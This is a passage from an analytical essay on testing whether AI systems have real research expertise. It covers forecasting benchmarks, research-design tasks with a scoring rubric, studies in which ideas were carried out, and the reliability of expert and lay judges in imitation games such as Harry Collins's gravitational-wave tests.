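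In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) asked models and neuroscientists to choose between two abstracts, one with the real findings and one with altered findings. Models identified the real one 81.4% of the time and 171 neuroscientists 63.4%, according to The Decoder's *LLMs can outperform neuroscientists at predicting research outcomes*. But authors write an abstract's background after seeing the results, so the real findings probably fit it better than altered ones do. Wen and colleagues point out that even a small model, Llama-2-7B, scores above 80% after training on this task. A candidate may need only a good sense of how neuroscience papers read to do well on this test.

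Open answers are hard to score fairly because a problem may have several good solutions, and a grader who compares answers with the published solution will mark down the other good ones. Nobody gave CUSP's open questions to people, so we don't know what an expert would score.

### The people in the comparison

Wen and colleagues recruited 25 experts in natural language processing and took the majority vote of five on each pair. Their system got 29 of 45 pairs right, and the majority vote got 22. If we treat the two scores as independent, the 95% interval for the system's lead is −5 to 36 percentage points. Wen and colleagues chose the pairs from topics the experts knew, and 68% of the experts had published on their topic, but the experts spent only about nine minutes on each pair. Counting only the best expert on each topic raises the human score to 27, but Wen and colleagues picked these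 experts by their results on the same pairs.

The experts did no better than chance, which matters more to an examiner than the small sample. A right answer is about as likely from a guesser as from one of these experts (a likelihood ratio of about 1), so the pairs can't identify the kind of expertise these experts have. The system may have a skill that the experts lack, or the pairs may have been too close for people to judge in nine minutes.

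Pooling makes human forecasts harder to beat because individual errors partly cancel, so a model that matches a pooled forecast has probably beaten most of the people in the pool. In *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024), the pooled forecasts of 119 experts had a correlation of 0.87 with the results of one large experiment, compared with 0.89 for GPT-4's forecasts and only 0.07 for GPT-3.5's.

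In CUSP, people beat GPT-4o on 100 advances in AI when both had the same evidence. They got 73.0% right on whether an advance would happen, compared with 52.5% for GPT-4o, and 67.0% on which approach would work, compared with 40.0%. But many of the advances had already happened, and although participants had to skip any they recognised, they may have half-remembered others. GPT-4o is also much older than GPT-5.4, so the result doesn't show how a current system would do.

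Asking candidates to judge which outcomes are predictable tests expertise better than measuring their accuracy alone. In SciPredict, experts and models were about equally accurate, but Sehwag and colleagues also asked them to rate how predictable each outcome was without running the experiment. Experts were right about 5% of the time on outcomes they rated least predictable and about 80% of the time on those they rated most predictable. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% whatever rating they gave, but it rose with the experts' ratings, so the models did better on the predictable questions without being able to identify them. An examiner can test this ability by giving candidates 50 planned experiments and asking them to forecast only the ten they are surest of.

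The 80% figure calls for some caution because, with an overall accuracy of about 20%, at most about a fifth of the experts' answers can have been in the top category. Newer models may also have caught up. Vivalt asked models for ranges that should contain the result 80% of the time, and the ranges contained it about that often. The models also tended to give wider ranges for effects that were harder to predict.

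### Getting the size right

Ashokkumar and colleagues found a strong correlation between GPT-4's predictions and the real effects, with accuracy similar to that of pooled human forecasts. In an earlier working paper on the project, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues put the correlation at 0.85. But the predicted effects were too large. *KI in der Sozialwissenschaft*, an article in the German newspaper taz, reports that they were about twice the real size and that people exaggerate in the same way. Correlation doesn't measure this error, because forecasts that are all exactly twice the real effect still have a correlation of 1. If the exaggeration is consistent, the user can correct it by halving the forecasts. Correlations were lower on a second set of 15 very large studies, some of them in the field, so an examiner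 can't assume that skill at predicting survey experiments carries over to other kinds.

Bansal and colleagues scored predictions about the machine-learning programs by R², the share of the variation that predictions and outcomes have in common. They also fitted a line to the predicted changes in score against the actual changes. For Opus 5.5 the slope was 0.61, so when a program's score changed by 2 units, the model had predicted a change of about 1.2 on average. They conclude that all five models underestimate how much an idea will change the score.

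Almost any forecaster with incomplete knowledge, even a well-calibrated one, will look timid when an examiner sorts the results by outcome. The largest changes are partly due to things that nobody could foresee, including luck, since each program ran only once. A fairer check is to group the results by predicted change and see how large the real changes were. The slope of real changes against predicted ones is R² divided by the first slope. For Opus 5.5 it is 0.49/0.61, or about 0.8, so real changes were about 80% as large as it had predicted. For the other four models, the slope is between 0.62 and 0.72. On this reading, all five models overestimated the effects of the ideas.

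### What regularities alone can achieve

Training on past results raised scores substantially. On the full set of 1,585 pairs in Wen and colleagues, GPT-4.1 went from 51.9% to 77% after training. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained a small model on pairs from public leaderboards. It reached 77.1%, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 without such training.

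Wen and colleagues describe the untrained models as no better than random guessing, but their scoring was strict. Each model judged every pair of ideas twice, with the order reversed the second time, and inconsistent answers counted as wrong. A model that guessed independently each time would be right both times for only 25% of pairs. A model that scored 51.9% may have been right about most of the pairs it judged consistently.

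A trained system could be learning which ideas are good, or only what published results have in common. Published papers favour methods that worked, newer methods tend to beat older ones, and more computation tends to help. To measure how well such patterns predict results, the examiner can fit a simple statistical model to features such as the length of each description, its date and the number of equations. The model's test score shows how well a system can do without understanding any of the ideas.

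Wen and colleagues looked for shortcuts by dividing their pairs according to whether a cue pointed to the winner. A forecaster that always chose the longer description, for example, would be right only when the longer one won. The trained system slightly favored longer descriptions. Its accuracy hardly depended on whether the newer idea had won, and adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas didn't mislead it. The researchers then tested 289 of the hundreds of other cues that a language model suggested. The system averaged 81.3% when the cue pointed to the winner and 68.5% when it didn't. No single cue seems to explain its accuracy, but a combination of weak ones might, and this method wouldn't detect that.

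A system can also predict a result correctly because it has read about the task. All eight tasks used by Bansal and colleagues are past public competitions, which people have probably discussed at length online. In one, the goal was to predict which requests for a free pizza had succeeded. A proposed change added a column showing whether the giver's username was known. This greatly improved the score, presumably because a request usually has a giver only if it succeeded. Opus 5.5 predicted the gain almost exactly, but it may have read about the column's effect rather than worked it out.

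Unpublished ideas are a harder test, because nobody has selected them for success. Wen and colleagues obtained 33 pairs, each consisting of a new idea and an existing method, from a project in which researchers had spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each idea. Their system picked the winner in 21 pairs, or 63.6%, with a 95% interval of about 47% to 78%, which is compatible with guessing. An examiner would also want to know how often the existing method had won, because a system could get that score by always choosing it.

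If a system beats experts by using regularities alone, it still has a real ability that is useful for deciding which experiments to run first, and much of what experts call intuition may work the same way. Its score is good evidence of skill at forecasting ordinary experiments, but may not show that it can judge unusual proposals, because the regularities come from the kinds of ideas people have already tried.

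The examiner can separate the two abilities with cases where the usual pattern should fail, such as an elaborate method that experts expect to lose to a simple one. Wen and colleagues looked at pairs in which the more mathematical idea had lost. Human experts often picked that idea anyway and the trained system did not, which is evidence in the system's favour. But the researchers knew the results when they chose the pairs, so the pattern may have failed in some of them by chance. To avoid selecting such cases, the examiner can have experts choose them before the results are in and write down why the pattern should fail.

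### Whether the explanation helps

A system can forecast well without giving usable reasons. Wen and colleagues' best version gave only its choice, and versions trained to reason first scored about 48%. If a candidate explains its forecast, and the explanation captures why an experiment will succeed, that explanation should help someone else predict the result.

*Predictive Credit* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an explanation improves predictions. The same forecaster predicts a result three times, once from a description of the experiment alone, once with the explanation added, and once with an explanation from another case added instead. The explanation helps if it reduces the error compared with the description alone. It should also produce a smaller error than the borrowed explanation, because any explanation might make a forecaster more careful.

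They applied the test to 336 planned experiments in machine learning, with a DeepSeek model writing the explanations and making the forecasts. Seventy-two of these experiments changed how a program predicts whether chemicals are toxic. Forecasts of the resulting change in the program's accuracy measure were off by an average of 0.0206 without an explanation, 0.0204 with the right one and 0.0202 with a borrowed one. The explanations did make the forecaster more consistent. The right explanation reduced the gap between two forecasts of the same result by 65%, and a borrowed one reduced it by 59%. An examiner who asked each question twice and took agreement as a sign of knowledge would have been misled.

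The forecaster could use a good explanation: its error fell by 2.6 percentage points when the researchers supplied a mechanism they knew to be right. But the comparison with borrowed explanations was weak in the toxicity experiments, because each borrowed explanation came from the same change to the same task with a different random starting point. The change had an effect in the same direction in 27 of 36 such pairs, so many borrowed explanations may have been nearly right. Ning and colleagues rightly call the benefit of the model's own explanations unconfirmed.

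An examiner can run the same comparison by giving capable outsiders explanations from experts and from the candidate. The examiner must first remove any stated probability or predicted direction, or the outsiders will copy it. Suppose the outsiders have a Brier score of 0.21 without help, 0.17 with the experts' reasons, and 0.21 with the candidate's, while the candidate's own forecasts score 0.12. Then the candidate predicts better than the outsiders, but its stated reasons don't convey what makes it accurate. A user could rely on its forecasts for similar experiments, but would have no reason to trust its explanation of why an experiment will work.

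## Asking for designs and carrying them out

In a forecasting test, somebody else has already chosen the question, the method and the measurements. An examiner can instead give the candidate a goal and ask it to plan the work. The candidate then has to work out which facts matter, whereas a question usually includes them. The plan shows which constraints the candidate noticed, what it would measure first, what it would give up to stay within the budget, and what result would change its mind.

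Much of any research plan gives no evidence of expertise. Most grant applications promise a control group and a discussion of limitations, and a system without expertise can copy these promises from the thousands of applications it has read. The examiner therefore needs a task on which the standard plan fails.

### A template and an example

The form used in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) is a good starting point. It asks for the problem, motivation, method, step-by-step experiment plan, test cases, and fallback plan. The examiner can add a tight budget, an obstacle that appears only in the background documents, and new data that arrive after the candidate submits its first plan.

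| Part of the task | What the examiner supplies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A decision that depends on the results | A town is considering air filters for its classrooms, to reduce absences through illness |
| Budget | Too little for the most thorough plan | 60 filters for 120 classrooms, one school year, one part-time assistant |
| Hidden obstacle | A fact that makes the standard plan fail | The building plans show that the classrooms are in pairs, and each pair shares an air duct |
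| New data | A complication partway through | After one term, the rooms with filters have 4% fewer absences, but teachers in a third of them have switched the filters off because of the noise |

The standard plan is to toss a coin for each pair of neighbouring rooms, put a filter in one, and compare the two. This usually works well because neighbouring rooms are alike in most ways, but here air moves between them, so one filter may clean both rooms and the comparison may show no difference however well the filters work. A better plan is to put filters in both rooms of 30 randomly chosen pairs and in neither room of the other 30. This loses the close comparison between neighbours and has fewer independent units, so it can detect only larger effects. Before fitting all the filters, a careful planner would run one for an afternoon and measure the dust in the room next door.

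For the second stage, the examiner can tell every candidate that the town has adopted this better plan, so they all face the same decision. Leaving out the rooms where teachers switched the filters off could bias the result, because those teachers may have had unusually large or unusually quiet classes, with different absence rates to begin with. Comparing all 30 pairs that received filters with the 30 that didn't gives the effect of handing out these filters, which is 4%. If a filter does nothing when it is off, the effect where filters ran is about 4% divided by two thirds, or 6%, so a quieter model might be worth buying.

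| What to mark | 2 points | 1 point | 0 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint | Notices the shared air and assigns filters by pair | Lists shared air as a limitation but keeps the standard plan | Misses it |
| First measurement | Tests how much air the rooms share | Plans a general trial run that might reveal it | Starts with the full trial |
| Sacrifice | Says which effects will be too small to detect | Accepts fewer comparisons without saying what this costs | Promises everything within the budget |
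| Change of mind | Names a result that would argue against buying filters | Says only that a small effect would be disappointing | Would recommend filters whatever the result |
| New data | Keeps all the pairs in their groups and estimates the effect of running filters separately | Keeps the groups but ignores the noise | Leaves out the pairs with filters off |

The examiner still has to pilot the task. Textbooks on trials discuss treatments that spill over to the control group, so a current model may well notice the shared ducts. A real task would need an obstacle that the pretenders miss. As with the thermometers, the examiner also needs a version in which the standard answer is right, which here means giving every room its own duct.

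The new data matter because research ideas usually change during a project. In *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, Li and Chen (2026) traced how eight ideas developed. In each case, the decisive change affected one part of the idea and came from a particular result or paper. Most of the 35 AI research systems they compared instead rewrite the whole idea each round. A grader can therefore check whether the candidate revises the part of its plan that the new data affect and keeps the rest.

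### Research ideas before and after execution

A plan can be rated highly and still not work. In a 2024 study, Si and colleagues paid 49 natural language processing researchers to write one idea each for improving language models through better prompts. An agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote ideas on the same topics. A model then rewrote all the ideas in one style, and 79 researchers rated them without knowing their source.

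The reviewers gave the agent's ideas an average of 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the researchers' ideas 4.84. An examiner who assumed that the researchers were experts and the agent was not would have had to treat a high novelty score as evidence against expertise. The researchers may not have submitted their best ideas, though. Of the 49, 37 came up with their idea during the study, and on average the researchers ranked their ideas in about the top 43% of those they had worked on.

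The reviewers' overall scores had a correlation of 0.85 with excitement and only 0.10 with feasibility, so proposing something impractical did little to lower a writer's score. The researchers also split each idea's reviewers into two groups, which agreed on whether the idea belonged in the top or bottom quarter only 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

For *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out 19 of the human ideas and 24 of the AI ones, assigned at random within each researcher's preferred topics. The recruits spent an average of 103 hours on each project and wrote a short paper about it. Another 58 researchers reviewed the papers and code, again without knowing whether the ideas came from people or AI.

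| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more after execution than the human ideas' did, on all four measures. The human ideas finished ahead, but with only 43 ideas that lead could be due to chance. So the AI ideas lost their advantage, but the study doesn't establish that they were worse. The correlations between scores before and after execution were mostly weak, and the one for the excitement of AI ideas was moderately negative.

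Reviewers of the plans often assumed that the method would work. One wrote of an AI idea, "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough, it would be a solid paper". Reviewers of the finished projects could see the results, and also noticed missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements that the earlier reviewers had almost entirely overlooked.

The researchers who carried out the ideas could change details of the experiments but not the method, and they had to record every change. They changed the metric 13 times across the 24 AI ideas and 5 times across the 19 human ones. Six AI ideas also called for human raters, whom the researchers replaced with automatic scoring to save time and money. Leaving out these six ideas didn't alter the main result. An examiner should keep a similar record, because it shows what the planner failed to consider. One participant found an idea so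 vague that they had to supply the details of the method themselves. Si and colleagues dropped that project, but a test of design should count it as a failure.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now an old model, and all the ideas were about prompts, so the size of the drop is a poor guide to how a current system would do in another field. The weak link between a plan's score and its outcome may last longer, because it is partly due to what reviewers can't see in a plan.

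### Telling a tested idea from an untested one

Li and Chen asked whether a judge who reads only the text can recognise an idea that somebody later carried out. They started with 26 early versions of research ideas. For each one, a language model summarised the version its authors later carried out, using the abstract of their paper with the results removed. The same model also wrote its own improved version of the early idea, in one attempt and without tools, but nobody tested these versions.

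The judge was a newer language model. It saw each pair in both orders, and only consistent preferences counted.

| Criterion | Preferred the authors' version | Preferred the untested rewrite | Inconsistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 19 | 3 | 4 |
| Excitement | 21 | 4 | 1 |
| Feasibility | 8 | 16 | 2 |
| Effectiveness | 10 | 13 | 3 |
| Overall | 13 | 10 | 3 |

The judge did worst on feasibility and effectiveness, the qualities that execution tests most directly. It chose the rewrite in 43% of the pairs where it had a consistent overall preference (95% interval 26% to 63%). The rewrites averaged 641 words, compared with 504 for the authors' versions, and model judges tend to favour longer texts. Letting the judge search the literature didn't help. Its preference for the authors' version on novelty fell to 13 pairs against 9, partly because several rewrites made claims too general for a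 search to contradict.

Nobody carried out the ten rewrites that the judge preferred overall, so some of them may have been better ideas. The study shows only that this judge often couldn't tell which idea researchers had pursued. No people judged the pairs, so the study doesn't show how well experts would have done.

### Comparing plans with what researchers did next

An examiner who lacks the resources to carry out a design can compare it with work others have since done. For *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave agents based on six language models the literature of four areas of computer science up to the end of 2025, collected more than 90,000 research proposals from them, and compared these with papers that appeared between January and August 2026. Two of the models were trained before 2026, so they can't have seen the papers.

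A model summarised each document under five headings: type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. For every 2026 paper, the system found the five most similar proposals and checked which headings matched. Each heading had a weight of −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the share of human papers that matched another human paper under that heading, so rarer kinds of match counted for more. In the area of automated research, 38% of papers shared a motivation with at least one of their five nearest neighbours and 3% shared a research plan, so a matching plan counted about 3.7 times as much as a matching motivation.

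The proposals reached 18% of the level at which the 2026 papers matched one another, and 26% on a separate measure based on the literature they cited. The usual set of 300 proposals was much smaller than the set of human papers, which makes matches less likely, but the gap remained with equal numbers of proposals and papers. The models came closer to the human papers on what to study than on how to study it. When assigned a topic in automated research, DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched 3.4% of the human papers on the problem and 0.1% on the plan. Other human papers matched 19.1% and 3.0%, respectively.

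This may penalise good ideas that nobody else has had, as may the open-answer questions in CUSP. To check, Zhong and colleagues had eleven reviewers rate 96 proposals and 96 of the papers without being told which were which. The reviewers scored expected success from 0 to 100, giving an average of 54 to proposals with a human counterpart, 47 to proposals without one, and about 71 to the papers. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the unmatched proposals were weaker ideas, rather than good ones that researchers had missed.

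That conclusion goes too far. Reviewers guessed that 86% of the proposals were AI-written, compared with 39% of the papers, so the blinding didn't work well. Researchers also tend to publish projects that succeeded, which gives the papers an advantage on expected success. Most importantly, nobody carried out any of the proposals, and the execution study had already shown that reviewers' expectations may be a poor guide to results.

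Scoring models by how many human ideas they match can also rank them wrongly. Llama 4 Scout matched more human ideas than the other five models, but reviewers gave its proposals the lowest overall rating, 22.5. DeepSeek-V4-Flash received the highest rating, 46.9, but was among the models that matched the fewest. The test included none of the strongest current models, so the scores don't show how they would do.

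A single design's failure to match is almost no evidence that the system lacks expertise. In automated research, 97% of the human papers had a research plan that none of their nearest neighbours shared, so most experts would fail too. The comparison is more useful for choosing which designs to carry out. An unmatched proposal that experts rate highly is a good choice, because it may be one of the good ideas that the method penalises.

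### Letting the candidate do the whole project

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had agents carry out their own designs. They took one research question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The first question was how to separate a language model's personality into traits and control them by changing the model's internal weights. The second was how to build a detector that warns when a certain kind of model becomes less accurate on new data. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 of model use, separate computing power for experiments, and web access.

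The original authors then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission. On a scale of 1 to 6, they gave the personality paper a 2 and the detector paper a 1, both clear rejections.

The agents had managed nearly all the engineering without help. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired rented machines that kept crashing. Their first hypotheses also resembled the authors' own, so they might have passed a test that ended with the opening plan. They went wrong when the results came in, rejecting promising ideas after small experiments on artificial or hand-picked data. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The other rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours and then, with more than 100 hours left, decided to argue that no such detector could work.

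Both agents could ask AI reviewers for criticism, and the reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the authors later raised. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. David Africa, one of the authors, observed that the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one". Both agents finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. GPT-5.6 Sol repeated the detector project and made many of the same mistakes, although it spent its full $3,000 in just over two days.

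Two questions are a small sample, and newer models have appeared since. The authors knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. The agents also had to submit a paper even if they found nothing, which may have pushed them towards a negative result. No expert tried to answer either question in six days, so experts' pass rate is unknown, as in First Proof. The study is still a good reason to include new data in a design task, because the agents did well until they had to respond to evidence.

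### Separating the design from the engineering

When a candidate carries out its own design and fails, the fault may be in the code. Kirgis and colleagues could largely rule this out by reading the agents' logs. An examiner can also give every design to the same group of skilled people, as Si and colleagues did. Reviewers rated the human and AI projects almost equally for faithfulness to the original idea (6.48 and 6.42 out of 10) and equally for code quality, so poor engineering is unlikely to explain why the AI ideas' scores fell more. But skilled people also repair weak designs, which is another reason to record their changes.

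A good design can also produce a negative result because the hypothesis is false. If the town runs the better trial and finds that the filters are useless, the planner has still done well. Graders should therefore judge whether the experiment could have answered the question, and give no extra marks for a positive result.

Even so, one project is weak evidence. Suppose 50% of experts' designs and 20% of pretenders' designs lead to an experiment that answers its question. A success then has a likelihood ratio of 2.5, and a failure 0.625. Three successes in four independent projects give a combined ratio of 2.5³ × 0.625, or about 10, which would raise a candidate's chance of being an expert from 20% to about 71%.

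Four projects may be expensive. Si and colleagues paid $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, or about $2,600 per project before computing costs. In the earlier study, a review of a written idea cost $25.

### Choosing what to carry out

An examiner should carry out every design when each run takes few resources, as with small computer experiments, or when there are only a few designs and people will rely on the candidate's work without checking it. A simulation can reduce the resources needed for each run. For the classroom task, the examiner could program a virtual school in which air moves between paired rooms and filters reduce absences by 6%, then run each design a thousand times. A plan that puts a filter in one room of each pair would almost never show the effect. However, a simulation includes only the obstacles its programmer thought of.

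When there are many designs and each is expensive to carry out, the examiner should test a random sample, drawn after all the plans are in so that the candidate can't put its effort into the ones that count. The examiner shouldn't simply pick the plans with the best marks, because nobody yet knows whether those marks predict anything. If 8 of 40 designs have a fatal flaw, a random 10 will include at least one of them about 92% of the time. If only one design has such a flaw, the sample will miss it 75% of the time, so sampling is a poor safeguard when a single bad design could do serious harm. The examiner can also draw half the sample from plans with high marks and half from plans with low marks. If the two halves turn out equally well, the marks probably don't predict much.

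When even a few full projects would take too long, the examiner can carry out only the steps on which experts and pretenders differed in the pilot. In the classroom task, these might be the afternoon's test of shared air and the decision about the switched-off filters. The candidate can work from real or simulated data for those steps, so nobody has to run a year-long trial. The examiner should still carry out a complete design occasionally, because a new pretender may fail at a step that earlier ones got right.

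## Choosing judges and checking what they can detect

Somebody has to read a proof or a research design and decide whether it is good. First Proof used specialist mathematicians as referees, and other tests have used students, members of the public or language models. The choice of judge affects the strength of the evidence as much as the choice of question does. Suppose experts give a good answer to a question 80% of the time and pretenders 30%. If the judge never makes a mistake, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.3, or 2.7. A judge who passes 90% of the good answers and 10% of the poor ones lowers the ratio to 0.74/0.34, or 2.2. One who passes 70% of the good answers and 40% of the poor ones lowers it to 0.64/0.49, or 1.3, which is too weak to make the question of much use.

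### Harry Collins takes two tests

The best illustration is a pair of tests taken by Harry Collins, the sociologist of gravitational-wave physics. In the first, which *Nature* reported in 2006, a gravitational-wave physicist put seven technical questions to Collins and to another physicist in the field. Nine other gravitational-wave physicists then read the seven pairs of answers with the names removed, knowing that Collins was one of the two writers. Seven said they couldn't tell which one he was, and two picked Collins as the physicist.

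The first test included nobody the nine judges should have rejected, so its result doesn't show that they could detect a non-expert. They might have been just as undecided about an astronomer. The second test, in 2015, added that comparison. A physics professor at Cardiff wrote eight new questions, and nine people answered them: three gravitational-wave physicists, three astronomers or astrophysicists from the same department, two social scientists who knew Collins's work, and Collins. The markers received all 72 answers in random order and gave each one between 1 point (does not know gravitational-wave physics) and 4 (knows it), so a full set could score at most 32. Each column of the table gives the average marks from one group of markers.

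| Who answered | 4 gravitational-wave physicists | 2 informed social scientists | 2 other social scientists | Collins | 2 physicists from other specialties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 | 23 | 22 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 | 28 | 18 |
| 3 astronomers or astrophysicists | 19 | 23 | 17 | 13 | 18 |
| 2 informed social scientists | 17 | 20 | 19 | 11 | 18 |

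The answers are the same in every column. The specialists scored their peers eight points above the astronomers, so an examiner using their marks could set a pass mark between the two groups. The other social scientists separated those groups by only two points and gave the informed social scientists the same score as the physicists, so no pass mark would make their scores a useful test.

A physics degree wasn't enough to make a good judge. Collins later recruited the two markers in the last column, one from theoretical optics and one from particle physics. The optics marker gave the gravitational-wave physicists 25 and the astronomers 18. The particle physics marker gave them 19 and 18, which is close to random marking. Averaging the two markers' scores hides this difference, so an examiner needs to check each judge separately.

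The informed social scientists ranked the groups in nearly the same order as the specialists did, and in that respect they marked better than either of the outside physicists. Yet the specialists gave the lowest scores to answers from similar social scientists. It seems that people can learn to recognise a good answer before they can write one, and that listening to specialists talk about their field may help more than general training in the science. Two markers are too few to establish this.

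Collins separated the physicists from the astronomers by ten points, more than the specialists did. He gave himself 28, five more than he gave the physicists. He marked four months after answering and recognised only two of his own answers, but people tend to agree with what they have written, and some of his knowledge was out of date. He was also a generally strict marker, so an examiner should compare the gaps between groups in each judge's marks and give less weight to the marks themselves.

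### What the specialists had no chance to see

Collins said he could not do a calculation, contribute to a paper or help build the apparatus. The specialists still gave him 25 points out of 32, and one of the eight questions suggests how he did it. The question was how the sensitivity of an existing detector would change at different frequencies if its laser were ten times as powerful. The stronger laser reduces the noise that comes from counting particles of light by a factor of about three (the square root of ten), which helps at high frequencies. It also pushes the mirrors around more, which hurts at low frequencies. A good listener can learn this from physicists over lunch. The question didn't require working out the frequency at which the loss begins to outweigh the gain, which takes mathematics.

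*Nature*'s headline was that a sociologist had fooled the physics judges. Collins objects that the first test was no hoax and that he had shown real understanding, much like that of a peer reviewer or the manager of a technical project. Both descriptions can be right, depending on what the test is for. Collins is an expert, and the specialists marked him correctly, if the examiner wants someone who can follow a technical argument and comment sensibly on it. But he is a pretender if the job is to work out a detector's sensitivity, and the difference between 25 and 27 points is almost no evidence that he can't do that.

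In the second case, the examiner would have had to ask for the calculation. Better judges wouldn't have helped, because the answers didn't include it. A person like Collins is therefore a valuable control. If judges mark him as highly as the experts, the test covers understanding but not calculation, and the examiner can say so when reporting a pass.

### Judging an imitator that has read everything

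Specialists also judged one of the earlier tests with a language model. In 2022, Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser trained GPT-3, a model long since surpassed, on 15 books and 269 articles by the philosopher Daniel Dennett (*Creating a large language model of a philosopher*, 2023). They asked Dennett ten questions and collected four answers to each from the model. Then 25 experts on Dennett's work tried to pick his answer out of the five. Guessing would have been right 20% of the time, and the researchers expected the experts to be right at least 80% of the time. The experts chose correctly 51% of the time, and readers of a philosophy blog, most of whom had a graduate degree in philosophy, did so 48% of the time. Members of the public got 24%, which is not reliably better than guessing.

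The researchers had made the quotation marks and dashes uniform and matched the lengths of the answers, but they missed another clue. In his answers to two questions, Dennett called fellow philosophers "Dave" and "Jerry", while the model used their surnames or a pronoun. The experts got those two questions right 80% and 76% of the time, compared with an average of 44% on the other eight.

One question was whether people could ever build a robot with beliefs. Eleven of the 25 experts chose the same machine-written answer, and five chose Dennett's. Dennett had answered that today's smart machines don't have beliefs, which seemed to conflict with his early work, and he later said he wished he had added a sentence. The experts could only compare each answer with what they knew of Dennett's views, and a model trained on his books can sometimes match those views better than an answer he worded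 carelessly.

In two tests reported in 2025, practitioners questioned a model and a colleague at the same time. Segersven and Arminen (2025), in *Can a machine talk the talk though not climb the rock?*, had rock climbers do this with ChatGPT-4. The model passed as a climber on several topics, but its answers about bodily experience, such as fear, revealed that it was not one. This was a pilot study with an old model. It also shows a difficulty with the method, because a question about fear on a rock face tests whether the candidate has climbed, and a candidate who hasn't could still give sound advice about a route.

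The other test used professional programmers. Segersven and Mannila, in *Introducing the Competence Imitation Game*, give one exchange from it but no accuracy figures. The judge asked what the two respondents did when they got stuck. The model listed sensible steps, including reading the error messages, splitting up the problem and asking colleagues. The programmer wrote that it depended on the problem, and that the last resort was a colleague who knew the topic. The judge correctly identified the programmer, reasoning that the answer shouldn't be straightforward because problems differ, and that the model's answer read like a list. The first reason is about programming, but the second is about style, and one line of instruction to the model could have removed that clue.

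### When judging by style goes wrong

A Finnish test shows how badly style can mislead judges. In May 2026, Segersven and Henttonen (*Cultural Competence in Context*, 2026) had 36 laypeople question another participant and ChatGPT 5.2 in Finnish about ordinary life in Finland, then decide which was the human. The researchers asked the model to write its own instructions for passing as human, and these told it to write casually, use everyday expressions and sometimes leave sentences incomplete. They added only a target length for each reply, based on the length of the human's.

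Researchers who run imitation games summarise the verdicts with the identification ratio:

identification ratio = (correct − incorrect) / (correct + incorrect + undecided)

The ratio is 1 if every judge is right, 0 if equal numbers are right and wrong, and −1 if every judge is wrong. In the Finnish test, a judge who gave the lowest of four confidence ratings counted as undecided. At the end of their games, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided, so the ratio was (17 − 16)/36, or 0.03.

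Segersven and Henttonen had expected the judges to beat chance, and they conclude that the model passed. But with 36 judges, the 95% interval runs from about −0.30 to 0.36. That includes panels in which twice as many judges are right as wrong, so the test can't show that the model was indistinguishable from a Finn. The ratio also doesn't distinguish a panel in which everyone is undecided from one in which half the judges are confidently right and half confidently wrong, because both score 0. The first panel has no evidence, while the second is using clues that work only some of the time. An examiner should publish the three counts along with the ratio.

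The judges also gave a verdict and a reason after each question, which makes it possible to see which clues worked.

| What the judge relied on | Verdicts | Identification ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Style of the language | 58 | −0.35 |
| Memories, feelings, tastes and routines | 73 | 0.14 |
| Known habits and limits of language models | 24 | 0.29 |
| Physical surroundings and senses | 14 | 0.00 |
| Consistency with earlier answers | 9 | −0.11 |

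In 23 of these verdicts, the judge took colloquial Finnish as a sign that the respondent was human. Two of those verdicts were right, 15 were wrong and 6 were undecided. One judge asked what advice the respondents would give their ten-year-old selves, and wrongly took the answer with a missing comma and a slang verb form to be the human's.

In earlier imitation games, where people imitated other people, language was the most accurate clue. Outsiders find it hard to write like locals, but language models don't, so judges who learned on human impostors may rely on a rule that now leads them to the wrong verdict. Confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy, since judges who had asked about personal experience, one of the better clues, ended up less sure of their final verdicts. The smaller differences in the table may be due to chance, and the two researchers initially disagreed on how to classify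 39% of the verdicts, but the failure of style as a clue is too large for either to explain.

### Removing the style

If style misleads judges, the examiner can remove it before they see the answers. Golub, Liang and Siniscalchi did this in *Human or Machine?* (2026) with exam problems in game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice. Professors wrote some of the problems and GPT-5 wrote the rest. A different model reduced each problem to a terse summary, then wrote a new problem from the summary that had to keep the original solution correct. All the problems ended up in the same voice.

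The judges were 67 students who had taken game theory, including 35 economics PhD students. Each classified 40 problems and earned 50 cents for every correct verdict. Their verdicts were right 50.9% of the time. If a judge is equally accurate on both kinds of problem, a verdict with that accuracy has a likelihood ratio of 0.509/0.491, or 1.04.

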